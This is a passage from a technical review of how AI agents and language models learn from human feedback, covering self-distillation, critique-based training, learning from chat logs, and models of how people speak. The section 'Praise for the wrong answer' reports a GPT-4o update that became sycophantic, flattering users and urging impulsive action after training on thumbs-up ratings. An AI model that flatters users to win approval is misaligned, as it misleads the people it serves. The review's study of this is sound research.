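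L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π̄(· | x, u, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the answer up to token t, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The bar means that training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed.

Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.9 to the "+" in its code that makes the range include n, and the teacher, after reading "Don't include n", gives it 0.1. The signal for that token is log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2, while tokens that both agree on get about zero. GRPO would lower the probability of the whole function, including the correct parts. In practice, the teacher has to be a slowly updated or otherwise restrained copy, because training eventually broke down without this.

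The test used 131 contest programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. But SDPO also shows the teacher a correct solution whenever the student has found one. With shorter training, error messages and test results alone took the model to 39.9%, correct solutions alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. So part of SDPO's gain comes from the model's own correct solutions rather than from criticism.

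Song and colleagues have their model answer a question, read a critique and answer again. Training then makes the second answer more likely in response to the original question alone. The second answer's reward is measured against the average reward of the first answers. If one of four first answers is right and all four rewrites are right, each rewrite gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the rewrites were compared only with each other, each would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them, even though the critique had led to four right answers. When the researchers instead trained on the whole two-turn conversation, the model learned to use criticism, but its first answers were usually no better than with GRPO.

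The text given to the teacher also matters. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares critiques that follow the student's solution step by step with a reference solution. Training with the critiques scored 16.1 points higher than GRPO and 5.3 points higher than training with the reference solution. A reference solution is worded differently throughout, so it pushes the student to change correct steps too, while a critique changes only the tokens where the reasoning fails. This partly addresses the problem of rewrites that add the motive but also drop the day of the week.

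| Method | Source of the words | Test | Reward only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | GPT-4o | Eight reasoning sets | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | Eight reasoning sets | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Tests and error messages | Contest programming | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Song and colleagues, self-distillation | A 235-billion-parameter model | Puzzles about liars | 37.3% | 80.2% |
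| Song and colleagues, self-distillation | A 235-billion-parameter model | Competition maths | 52.6% | 54.8% |

### Who wrote the feedback

No person wrote any of the feedback in that table. No person wrote the feedback for Kara and Ersoy either, who used a fixed critic model, or for the comparison in *MulFeRL* (2026), which reran SDPO with GPT-4o as the critic. This limits what the results imply about human teachers.

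The critics were unusually reliable and thorough. Zhang and colleagues used a critique only if its verdict agreed with the answer key, and otherwise asked the critic to try again. The critiques averaged 683 tokens, or roughly 500 words, per failed attempt. An owner who says "not the kitchen" gives far less detail and will sometimes be wrong.

The tasks also had answers that are right for everybody. A test can catch a program that crashes, but no test can check whether an owner minds finding the robot in the kitchen. Hübotter and colleagues leave tasks without such a test as an open question. Song and colleagues did include story writing, where their method scored 8.80 out of 10, but language models both supplied the feedback and judged the stories, so the gain shows improvement by a model's standards.

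Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3-8B criticise its own answers with the answer key in view, and it reached 68.1%, against 68.3% with GPT-4o as critic. Without the answer key it still reached 66.1%, above GRPO's 63.8%. Feedback that a model can write for itself helps it use abilities it already has, but in this report a person's remark matters because it contains information about the weights w, which the agent has no other way to know.

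There is less evidence from feedback written by people. People wrote the critiques in Scheurer and colleagues' summary experiment, but a reward model trained on comparisons did better there than training on the rewrites. The 2026 test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept real users' complaints in the context rather than training on them. Their earlier paper, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), trained models on feedback extracted from real chats and reported gains over baseline models, but it pooled the remarks of many users. So there is good evidence that language models can interpret ordinary corrections and that training on accurate feedback can have lasting effects, but no experiment here tests both together for one person's preferences.

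### Exploration, inspection and doubt

An agent that acts on the most natural reading of a conversation never tries something just to find out whether another reading is right. HELiX's lead over plain prompting in its two games supports this objection. In a related result, Hübotter and colleagues found that 30% of the teacher's new attempts produced the same test output as before when they showed it its own failed attempt, compared with 10% when they left the attempt out.

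Zhang and colleagues reply that Critique-GRPO keeps the model's answers more varied during training than GRPO does. But variety doesn't give the model a plan for resolving a doubt, and the researchers also found that more variety doesn't always mean better exploration. Adding a procedure like HELiX would be a better reply, but it means giving up the claim that a language model can interpret feedback without added structure.

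The second complaint is that nobody can check how the model interpreted a remark. In the regression, a designer can see that yellow now counts for −15.5. People can also read and correct notes and edited prompts. An owner who finds the note "never enter the kitchen" can change it to "not at night", although the model may not follow the note. Nobody can read changes to billions of parameters in this way.

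Song and colleagues' second method, feedback modelling, gives a partial speaker model, though they didn't design it for that purpose. It adds a penalty of −log π(u | x, y) to the training, so that the model learns to predict what a critic will say about an answer. The speaker model is therefore learned from data instead of written by hand. One could ask the trained model what complaint it expects about a summary that leaves out a motive and compare the reply with what the user says. Like the model in the theory of hindsight instructions, it predicts remarks from behaviour and not from what the person wants. Feedback modelling also reached 88.0% on the liar puzzles, ahead of self-distillation.

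The objection that a language model's interpretation comes with no stated uncertainty is harder to answer. With regression, the agent can use Σ to see which weights are still uncertain, and so when to ask. In SDPO, the teacher's probabilities do reflect some uncertainty. If the model couldn't tell which of two corrections "Don't include n" called for, it would split its probability between them, and the student would learn the split. But the model also splits its probability between equivalent ways of writing the same code, so an agent can't tell from the probabilities whether it should ask what the user meant. Asking the model for its confidence, as QuickLAP does, helps only as far as the answer is accurate.

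### A borrowed guarantee

None of these training methods comes with a regret bound of its own. Zhang and colleagues try to supply some theory by borrowing the transfer eluder dimension from Xu and colleagues. They take over the example of the hidden solution, where hearing the position of the first error cuts the dimension from S^L to S × L. They then treat the dimension d as the number of candidates left to search and estimate the chance of success within M attempts as

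1 − exp(−M / d).

With ten options at each of five steps and 500 attempts, this gives a 0.5% chance of success for an agent told only that it was wrong (d = 100,000), and near certainty for one told where its first mistake is (d = 50).

The reduction in dimension is sound for that problem, but the estimate doesn't follow from it. The regret bound applies to HELiX, which discards every hypothesis that the feedback contradicts. Critique-GRPO keeps no hypotheses, so it can repeat a mistake that a critique has already identified. The dimension isn't a count of candidates either, since it can be infinite even when a single remark reveals the best action. The estimate also assumes that the model searches the reduced space evenly and that each critique finds the first error. The researchers checked the critic's verdicts against an answer key, but this doesn't show whether the critic located the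 error correctly.

The weaker claim that critiques can distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as rewards can still holds, because every critique ends in a verdict that matches the reward. Learning from critiques would therefore be no harder than learning from rewards for an algorithm like HELiX. This adds no guarantee for Critique-GRPO, which already receives the rewards.

Self-distillation gives up exactness in a similar way. Song and colleagues prove that training on rewrites follows the true reward gradient if each rewrite is weighted by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. If each token in a 100-token rewrite is 0.9 times as likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00003. A few other rewrites get enormous weights, which makes training unstable. Song and colleagues got better results without the weights. Hübotter and colleagues also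 say that their signal is a biased estimate of expected reward.

The direct measurement is the stronger argument for critiques. On the problems that Qwen3-8B kept failing after GRPO, a verdict alone led to a correct revision for 9% and a step-by-step critique for 20%. Explanations have a real advantage, but the result is far below the near certainty that the formula gives.

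## Whether people speak as the models assume

Zhang and colleagues could check their critic's verdicts against an answer key, but no such key exists for a robot owner's remarks. Each way of interpreting a remark therefore relies on an assumption about how people talk.

| View of a remark | Method | What the speaker has to do | Who would break the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | TAMER | Give the same action about the same number every time | A trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves |
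| Score | COACH | Give a number that tracks how far the action beats the agent's usual behaviour | A trainer who praises every step along the path |
| Evidence | Regression | Speak as warmly of a thing as it is worth, with errors that are independent | Someone who is polite about everything |
| Evidence | Rational speech acts | Choose words for their effect on the listener, after considering the alternatives | Someone who says the first thing that comes to mind |
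| Label | Hindsight instruction | Describe behaviour in the words people use for requests, and in the same way throughout | A teacher who says less as the learner improves |
| Constraint | HELiX | Make remarks that, on average, fit the truth at least as well as any false account | A user who is grateful for wrong answers |
| Text | Self-distillation | Mean what people usually mean by the same words | An owner with private shorthand |

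HELiX's assumption is among the weakest, because it allows vague and erratic speakers as long as their errors average out. The rational speech acts framework requires a stronger assumption, because its conclusions depend partly on what the speaker did not say. The assumption in the last row is the hardest to check, because it appears in no equation and depends on what the language model learned before interacting with the user.

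### Mistaking a plain speaker for a teacher

A strong assumption about the speaker lets an agent learn more from each remark, but it does more harm when it is false. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) analyses this trade-off for people who show a robot what to do. A *literal* person pursues the goal, while a *pedagogic* person acts so as to teach it. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

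In one example, a robot watches someone walk through a park to find out whether the grass is off limits. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either, but a teacher will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal puts the probability that the grass is off limits at two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is teaching is certain of it, because a teacher would otherwise have used the grass. If the person was not teaching, the second robot is wrong one time in three.

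Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and the pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the matching robots, and U for the payoff that person and robot share. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each robot is by definition the best one for its own kind of person, so a literal person does at least as well with the literal robot as with the pedagogic one, and a teacher does at least as well with the pedagogic robot as with the literal one. Someone who is teaching the literal robot also does at least as well with it as a literal person does. A teacher with a literal robot therefore never does worse than a literal person with a pedagogic robot, and Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice.

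The literal robot is safer in the sense that its worst case is better. The proof doesn't show that mistaking a literal person for a teacher loses more than the opposite mistake. Suppose that with a teacher, the pedagogic robot scores 10 and the literal robot 6, and that with a literal person, the literal robot scores 5 and the pedagogic robot 4. Treating a teacher as literal then loses 4 points, and treating a literal person as a teacher loses only 1. The pedagogic robot would do better on average if more than one person in five was teaching.

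Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on the recorded routes of 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the walker two points, which made eight possible rules, and the robot had to infer the rule from the route. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points a later learner would score after seeing their route, which gave them a reason to teach.

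The pedagogic robot did worst with the people who weren't teaching, as the proof predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the people who were teaching, although that difference was not significant. In simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. Real teachers evidently didn't follow the model, and only 70% of the people with a reason to teach fitted it better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have done better than the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

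A more accurate model of the teachers didn't help either. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. Suppose owners who want the robot in the living room usually say "living room" and sometimes "somewhere warm", while owners who want it in the kitchen say "kitchen" or "somewhere warm". A model can improve its predictions by getting the frequency of "kitchen" right, but this doesn't help the robot, because "kitchen" is already unambiguous. If the model gets the frequencies of "somewhere warm" wrong in the process, the robot will misinterpret the only ambiguous remark.

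These people moved through a grid without speaking. The evidence from speech gives more support to the assumption that people are teaching, since the pragmatic learner beat the literal one in the shape game. One likely reason is that a literal learner gets almost no information from a bare "pink circles", whereas a robot watching a route always gets some. The mushroom guides' preference for true descriptions is evidence against the assumption.

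### Verdicts and advice against the clock

A designer can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for, and people may be better at giving one kind than another. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared two kinds with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. After a briefing on the best strategy, each student trained one agent on Mountain Car, the valley task Knox and Stone had used. Ten students could press a key to approve or disapprove of the agent's last move, which added or subtracted one point of reward. The other ten could press a key for left or right, and the agent obeyed. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues call this informative advice, which is a form of corrective feedback. Students had about half a second per move and stopped when they thought the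 agent had learned or when they got tired.

The students who recommended moves were right about twice as often, measured against the known best move. They also intervened on more than twice as many moves (p = 0.04), from which the paper concludes that they were willing to help for longer. They intervened on almost twice as large a share of the moves where they could have done so, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.11). The paper calls it significant because it sets its threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another of its tests.

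The gap in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but much of it may come from people responding late. In Mountain Car, the best move usually stays the same from one moment to the next, so a student who presses "left" too late is usually still right. A late evaluation gets applied to a different move, and an untrained agent's next move is close to random. Bignold and colleagues propose this explanation, and the pattern of errors supports it, since recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best move changes. Delay isn't a problem for someone commenting on a finished summary, so the result is a reason to prefer advice for agents that act quickly, but it is weaker evidence about agents that wait for a reply.

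The students who gave verdicts approved 66% of the time on average, and one of them approved every time. Bignold and colleagues treat any figure above half as bias, but a learning agent deserves more approval than disapproval. Only approval of wrong moves would show that people are too generous, and the average doesn't separate that from approval of right moves.

### What chat users type

Real conversations show what people say when no researcher has asked them to teach. WildChat is a collection of more than a million conversations whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the users' messages. About 27% retried a request with some feedback, 5% retried one without any, and 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were retries with feedback. Satisfied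 users often leave, so an agent that learns only from messages learns mostly from people who are still dissatisfied.

Jin and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), uses the conversations in two ways. For *user-guided rewrites*, the model revises the answer that drew the complaint, and training favours the revision over the original. For *user-based rewards*, which also cover requests the user didn't follow up on, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst using a *persona*. A language model writes the persona from the user's past conversations, summarising in up to five points how the user likes the assistant to respond. Both versions then use direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer of a pair more likely relative to the worse one.

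The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on conversations from 100 users. A stronger model, o3, acted as the user and chose between the trained model's answers and ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answer | Wins when the model also sees the persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites that ignore the complaint | 46.3% | 47.3% |
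| Rewrites that use the complaint | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 51.3% | 52.5% |

The users' own words and histories added between 3 and 8 points, but most of the gain came from retraining that ignored them. Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but that comparison doesn't separate the two sources of gain. In a further test on mathematics and science, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that test were simulated and only pointed out where a solution went wrong.

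The gain from rewrites was 2.5 points without filtering and 23.4 with it. With filtering, a user's complaint was used only if a reward model scored the resulting rewrite at least as high as the original answer, and further rules removed unclear requests.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, seeing either the request alone or also the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. In the table, MT-Bench is a set of 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 marked the answers on both.

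| Model | Conversations | MT-Bench: request alone | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: request alone | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B | LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the hard ones. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before training and lower after training on complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state exactly what they want in WildBench requests, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows such requests less closely. When a reward model compared the two kinds of new answer on LMSYS, it preferred the one that used the complaint 19% of the time when given only the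 request, and 48% when also given the complaint.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) attribute results like the last one to the judges. They selected cases in which the answer revised with the user's remark fixed the fault and the answer revised without it did not. A strong language model judging the two side by side chose the fixed answer in only 34% of real cases for the larger of their two models and 54% for the smaller. The judge tended to reward changes of style and did worst on faults that a model could not have found without the user. These figures depend on the automatic check that agreed poorly with a human annotator on real chats. But on planted errors, where the check was reliable, the judge still chose the wrong answer or called a tie 45% of the time for the larger model.

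This is a good objection to comparing the answers directly. It is weaker against the WildBench scores, because those questions contained no complaint for a judge to overlook, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any model. The objection also suggests that RLHI's filter may discard the most informative corrections.

They also varied how much a remark revealed about a planted error. On the smaller model, the share of errors fixed rose from 49% to 81% with a full correction, to 66% when the remark named the problem, and to 60% when it said only that something was wrong. Uninformative speakers are therefore less of a problem for a language model than the table of assumptions might suggest.

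### Learning from the next message

Self-distillation removes the need for either a judge or a filter. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to 14,000 real conversations, using whatever the user typed next as the feedback. In SDPO, a copy of the model that is given the feedback teaches a copy that isn't. If a user asks for yes or no, gets a sentence and complains, training makes the tokens after the "yes" less likely.

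Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Three other scores rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Those conversations came from a subset that other researchers had selected because the users gave feedback. With a random sample of WildChat, the gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and performance on coding and mathematics fell by 0.6 points. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and lost 1.2 on coding and mathematics.

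These gains are small, but they came from unedited messages. The method tolerates noise because an unrelated follow-up gives training almost nothing to copy. When a user who had asked for an email next asked for 27 × 4, the teacher's probabilities barely changed. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that SDPO implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward, but the proof assumes an idealised user and a model that responds ideally to what the user says, so it still depends on an assumption about how people speak.

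### For this case or for good

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who receives a draft email and replies, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone". SDPO then makes words such as "Hey" and "Quick" less likely, and the researchers expect the model to write this user's later work emails more formally. This suits a user who dislikes chatty emails, but if the user wanted formality only because this email was going to a director, the model's next note to a close colleague will be too stiff.

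A remark such as "Rewrite in a formal tone" may be meant for one occasion or for all later ones, and its wording doesn't show which. Two of the methods assume an answer by default. The regression applies every remark permanently, and LILAC applies a correction to one movement. Only the listener that infers the speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead the speaker is thinking, doesn't assume an answer. But it relies on the form of the remark, which here is an instruction in both cases.

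The filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to set aside matters of personal taste kept 47.9% of real remarks, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. But the filter only separates general faults from personal ones, and does not identify whether a user wants a personal change always or only today. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes real feedback as often composite, and notes that existing collections record it per message or reduce it to an overall signal. "Shorter, and never call me Sir" combines a request for today with a permanent one, but such a collection would record one piece of feedback.

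### Complaints about an agent that has changed

The virtual-dog and shape-game studies showed that people judge an agent against its earlier behavior. Logged conversations add another problem, because the complaints in them are about an earlier model than the one being trained. Jin and colleagues describe a user who asked for a 2,000-word essay, received one of roughly 9,400 characters (perhaps 1,500 words), and replied, "i said 2000 + word". The complaint was fair, but a model that already writes 2,000 words on request would learn from it to write too much.

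RLHI has this problem. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers in between. Each complaint in the training data therefore follows an answer that its author never saw, so in the regression's terms the agent has attached the remark to the wrong f. Some complaints will still apply, and the reward model's filter may remove others. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the logged answers, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the complaints match the answers, but the model learns to avoid other models' mistakes rather than its own.

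Learning from live conversations would solve this, but it would also change what people say. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know that a model learns from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 messages, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. But the simulated user was another language model, which stated its preferences consistently before and after the switch. A person whose standards gradually rise gives a much less obvious signal.

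### Praise for the wrong answer

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

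Thumbs are scores, so the episode bears most directly on the first view in this report, but verbal feedback has the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. Any method that treats such praise as reliable will reinforce the answer. Jin and colleagues instruct their model to keep its rewrites safe even if the user suggests otherwise, which guards against harmful content but not against flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish well-meant signals from manipulative ones.

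It is debatable whether the flattered users broke any assumption. If they really wanted flattery, their ratings were honest evidence about w, and an agent that learned to flatter them learned correctly. The problem would then be that the agent serves w even when w conflicts with the user's interests. If they would have regretted the flattery later, their ratings were biased evidence, which HELiX's guarantee excludes. OpenAI leaned towards the second reading in its first statement on the episode, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An agent can't tell these cases apart from the ratings alone, because the user gives the same rating in both.

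### An experiment to measure the damage

These studies don't let us rank the views, because each tested its own method on its own speakers. The shape game could provide a common test, because researchers know w in that game and can compute regret. They would build seven learners, one for each row of the table of assumptions, and use the same language model to interpret the words for all seven, so that vocabulary would not affect the comparison. The hindsight-instruction learner would also need a request at the start of each round.

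New teachers would then play live under conditions that encourage each departure:

- a time limit, so that some remarks arrive late or without thought;
- a change of w halfway through, so that earlier remarks stop applying;
- a learner that gets better or worse on a fixed schedule, whatever the teacher says;
- a learner that compliments the teacher, to see whether praise rises when the score doesn't.

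Live games would show how teachers adapt. The researchers could also replay the recorded messages to every learner, mixing ordinary rounds with rounds from one of these conditions in known proportions. This would show how each learner's regret changes with the share of remarks that break its assumption. Sumers and colleagues used about 50 teachers per learner, plus replays, to detect gaps of 8 to 11 points, so seven learners would need about 350 teachers before adding any of the four conditions.

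Based on Milli and Dragan's proof, the pragmatic learner should do better while most people choose their words to teach the listener, and the literal learner should do better once enough of them don't. With the made-up payoffs above, the literal learner did better when fewer than one person in five was teaching. Nobody has measured where this change happens for speech.

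## Whether the kinds of feedback can be combined on one scale

Even an agent that knows exactly how its owner speaks must decide how much weight to give each remark. Suppose the owner says "Great job" about a robot's trip that passed through the kitchen and later says "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen". The remarks support different conclusions, and what the robot should conclude depends on which remark is the better guide to the owner's wishes.

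### The weight behind the answer

The regression of Sumers and colleagues shows the problem because it puts every kind of remark through the same update. In the worked example, the learner was praised (+17) for three pink objects and one yellow one, then told "yellow is bad" (−16). With a noise variance σ² of 0.5 for both remarks, it ended with 26.9 for pink and −15.5 for yellow.

Now suppose that praise is a much looser signal than description, with its noise variance raised to 50. The gain after the praise becomes (18.75, 6.25) / 65.6 = (0.29, 0.10), so the learner's estimates rise only to 4.9 for pink and 1.6 for yellow, instead of 19.8 and 6.6. "Yellow is bad" then lowers yellow to −15.6, almost exactly as before, and still raises pink slightly, to 6.1.

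| Noise variance of the praise | Noise variance of the description | Pink | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 26.9 | −15.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 6.1 | −15.6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 22.0 | −0.4 |

The teacher said the same words about the same behaviour in all three rows. In the shape game, the learner can usually avoid the yellow objects, so the difference between the rows would matter mainly when the learner compares corners. A household robot often has to accept something bad to get something good, for instance if the only way to the living room is through the kitchen. An agent that had to take one pink and one yellow object together would expect to gain 11.4 points using the figures in the top row and to lose 9.5 using those in the middle row.

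A noise variance of 50 is not unreasonable. It means a standard deviation of about 7 on a scale from −30 to 30, and changing one adjective can shift the sentiment score by 4 points. Sumers and colleagues chose a variance of 0.5 for every kind of remark because it made their agent score well, not because they had measured how closely people's tone follows what they want.

The researchers had assigned each teacher's code, so for every message they could have compared the sentiment ζ with f · w, the true value of whatever the message was about. Doing this separately for praise, corrections and descriptions would give the noise variance of each kind, from the scatter, and the rate at which its sentiment rises with value. If teachers say "excellent" about a haul worth 4 points per object but only "good" about a colour worth 8, praise needs scaling down before it can be compared with a description.

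### A reliability for each kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues' formula for feedback as a choice has a similar unmeasured number, β, which represents how reliably a person picks the best option. A high β is roughly equivalent to a low noise variance. Researchers had mostly set β to 1 or used one value for every type of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this does any harm.

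Their agent had to learn how much a person valued the colours of the squares on a grid. It could learn from demonstrations, choices between two routes, and the moment when the person stopped it. In an initial calibration stage, the researchers gave a simulated person four reward functions to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. The agent then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the agent with the fitted β had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β.

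Overestimating β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option, did more damage than underestimating it. If a person choosing between options worth 2 and 1 mistakenly picks the worse one, an agent that assumes β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 27% under the true reward function. An agent that assumes β = 10 gives it a probability of about one in 22,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward function. Underestimating β for someone who never makes mistakes does not cause such a severe error.

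Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β. Their proof omits the denominator of the formula, and the claim fails in simple cases. When β is 1, for example, a reward function that valued the same two options at 3 and 0 would give the correct choice a probability of 95%, compared with 73% under the true one. The advice to guess β low doesn't depend on this claim. For the regression, that advice is a reason to choose a larger noise variance, and the 6.1 for pink in the middle row is at least a possible value, unlike 26.9.

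The advice has an exception when the agent chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrating (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparing (β = 10). An agent that assumed 1 for both underrated the comparisons, and much of its regret came from asking for the wrong type of feedback. Even when every type had the same β, demonstrations were most informative if people were reliable, and comparisons were if they were not. A person giving a demonstration can pick any route, including many that reveal little, and an unreliable person often picks one of those. The agent can design a comparison so that either answer is useful. By analogy, asking an absent-minded owner "hall or living room?" might reveal more than waiting for a remark, though nobody has tested this with speech.

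A single β for each type of feedback can't describe every kind of human error. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who judged a route by its most intense moment, and people who were too optimistic about where their actions would lead. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two groups but not for the optimists, and the agent often still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. An owner who is polite about everything has a similar systematic bias. A lower β would make the agent give the compliments less weight, but it wouldn't correct for how generous they are.

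In a small test with real people, seven users each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. Fitting β helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people got nearly right. It helped most when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. This shows that reliability can differ enough between kinds of feedback to matter. None of the feedback was verbal, so the test doesn't show how much reliability differs between praise and advice.

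Calibration also requires a person to pursue a goal that the researchers chose. The shape game is designed to give players such a goal. A robot's owner could spend ten minutes pretending to want the robot in the hall, but people may speak more plainly when pretending than when they have just tripped over a robot. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β without a known goal, by averaging over the possible reward functions. But the formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so an owner with β = 2 who values the three rooms at 0, 1 and 1 talks exactly like an owner with β = 1 who values them at 0, 2 and 2. Two kinds of feedback from the same owner would still reveal the ratio of their reliabilities, which is what the agent needs to weigh one kind against the other.

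### Remarks that repeat one another

The regression counts each punctuated piece of a message as separate evidence. Suppose a teacher types "Great job! Keep it up! Excellent!" and each piece scores +17. With a noise variance of 50 for praise, the final estimate of the teacher's preference for pink is 12.8. Without the first two exclamation marks, the message would be one piece and the estimate would be 6.1, so punctuation alone can change the inferred preference.

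Statisticians have a standard correction. If n remarks have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five compliments are worth 1.7. But the correlation depends on why the teacher is repeating themselves. Five compliments on five different layouts are partly new evidence, and five in a row about one haul are hardly any. Nobody has measured ρ for either case.

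Using different kinds of feedback doesn't remove the problem. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write out the rule that earlier systems for robot arms relied on:

P(w | all feedback) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) × P(corrections | w) × P(rankings | w) × P(w).

The rule is valid if, given w, a person's demonstrations don't help predict how that person will correct the robot. This condition fails for someone who misjudges distances. They guide the arm too close to a shelf, then push it back towards the shelf when it keeps clear, so the rule counts one misjudgement as two pieces of evidence.

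Conversation can also cause the opposite mistake. A teacher who has typed "yellow is bad" has no reason to repeat it in the next round. A listener that interprets each message alone, and assumes the teacher would mention any important feature, will then infer that yellow hardly matters. To avoid both mistakes, an agent would need the probability of each remark given everything said before it, P(u | w, earlier remarks). This is a small change mathematically, but it requires a much more capable speaker model.

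### Different wishes behind the same remarks

Some uncertainty remains no matter how many remarks the agent hears. More praise for three pink objects and one yellow one, for example, would never have separated the value of the pink objects from that of the yellow one. Statisticians call a quantity *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data would leave several values possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far this affects several common sources of feedback.

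We can treat a source of feedback as a function X that turns a reward function R into data, such as the set of demonstrations a person with those wishes would give. If X(R₁) = X(R₂), no amount of data from X is enough to tell R₁ from R₂. Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen, the hall leads to the living room, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. One owner gives 10 points for reaching the living room and nothing else. Another gives the same 10 points, plus 0.9 whenever the robot enters the hall, minus 0.1 for each step it waits there and minus 1 when it leaves. On a direct trip, the extra rewards add up to 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and they cancel on every other route as well. An agent can't tell these owners apart from demonstrations or from comparisons between whole trips that start in the kitchen, but it could by asking about fragments, such as a single step into the hall.

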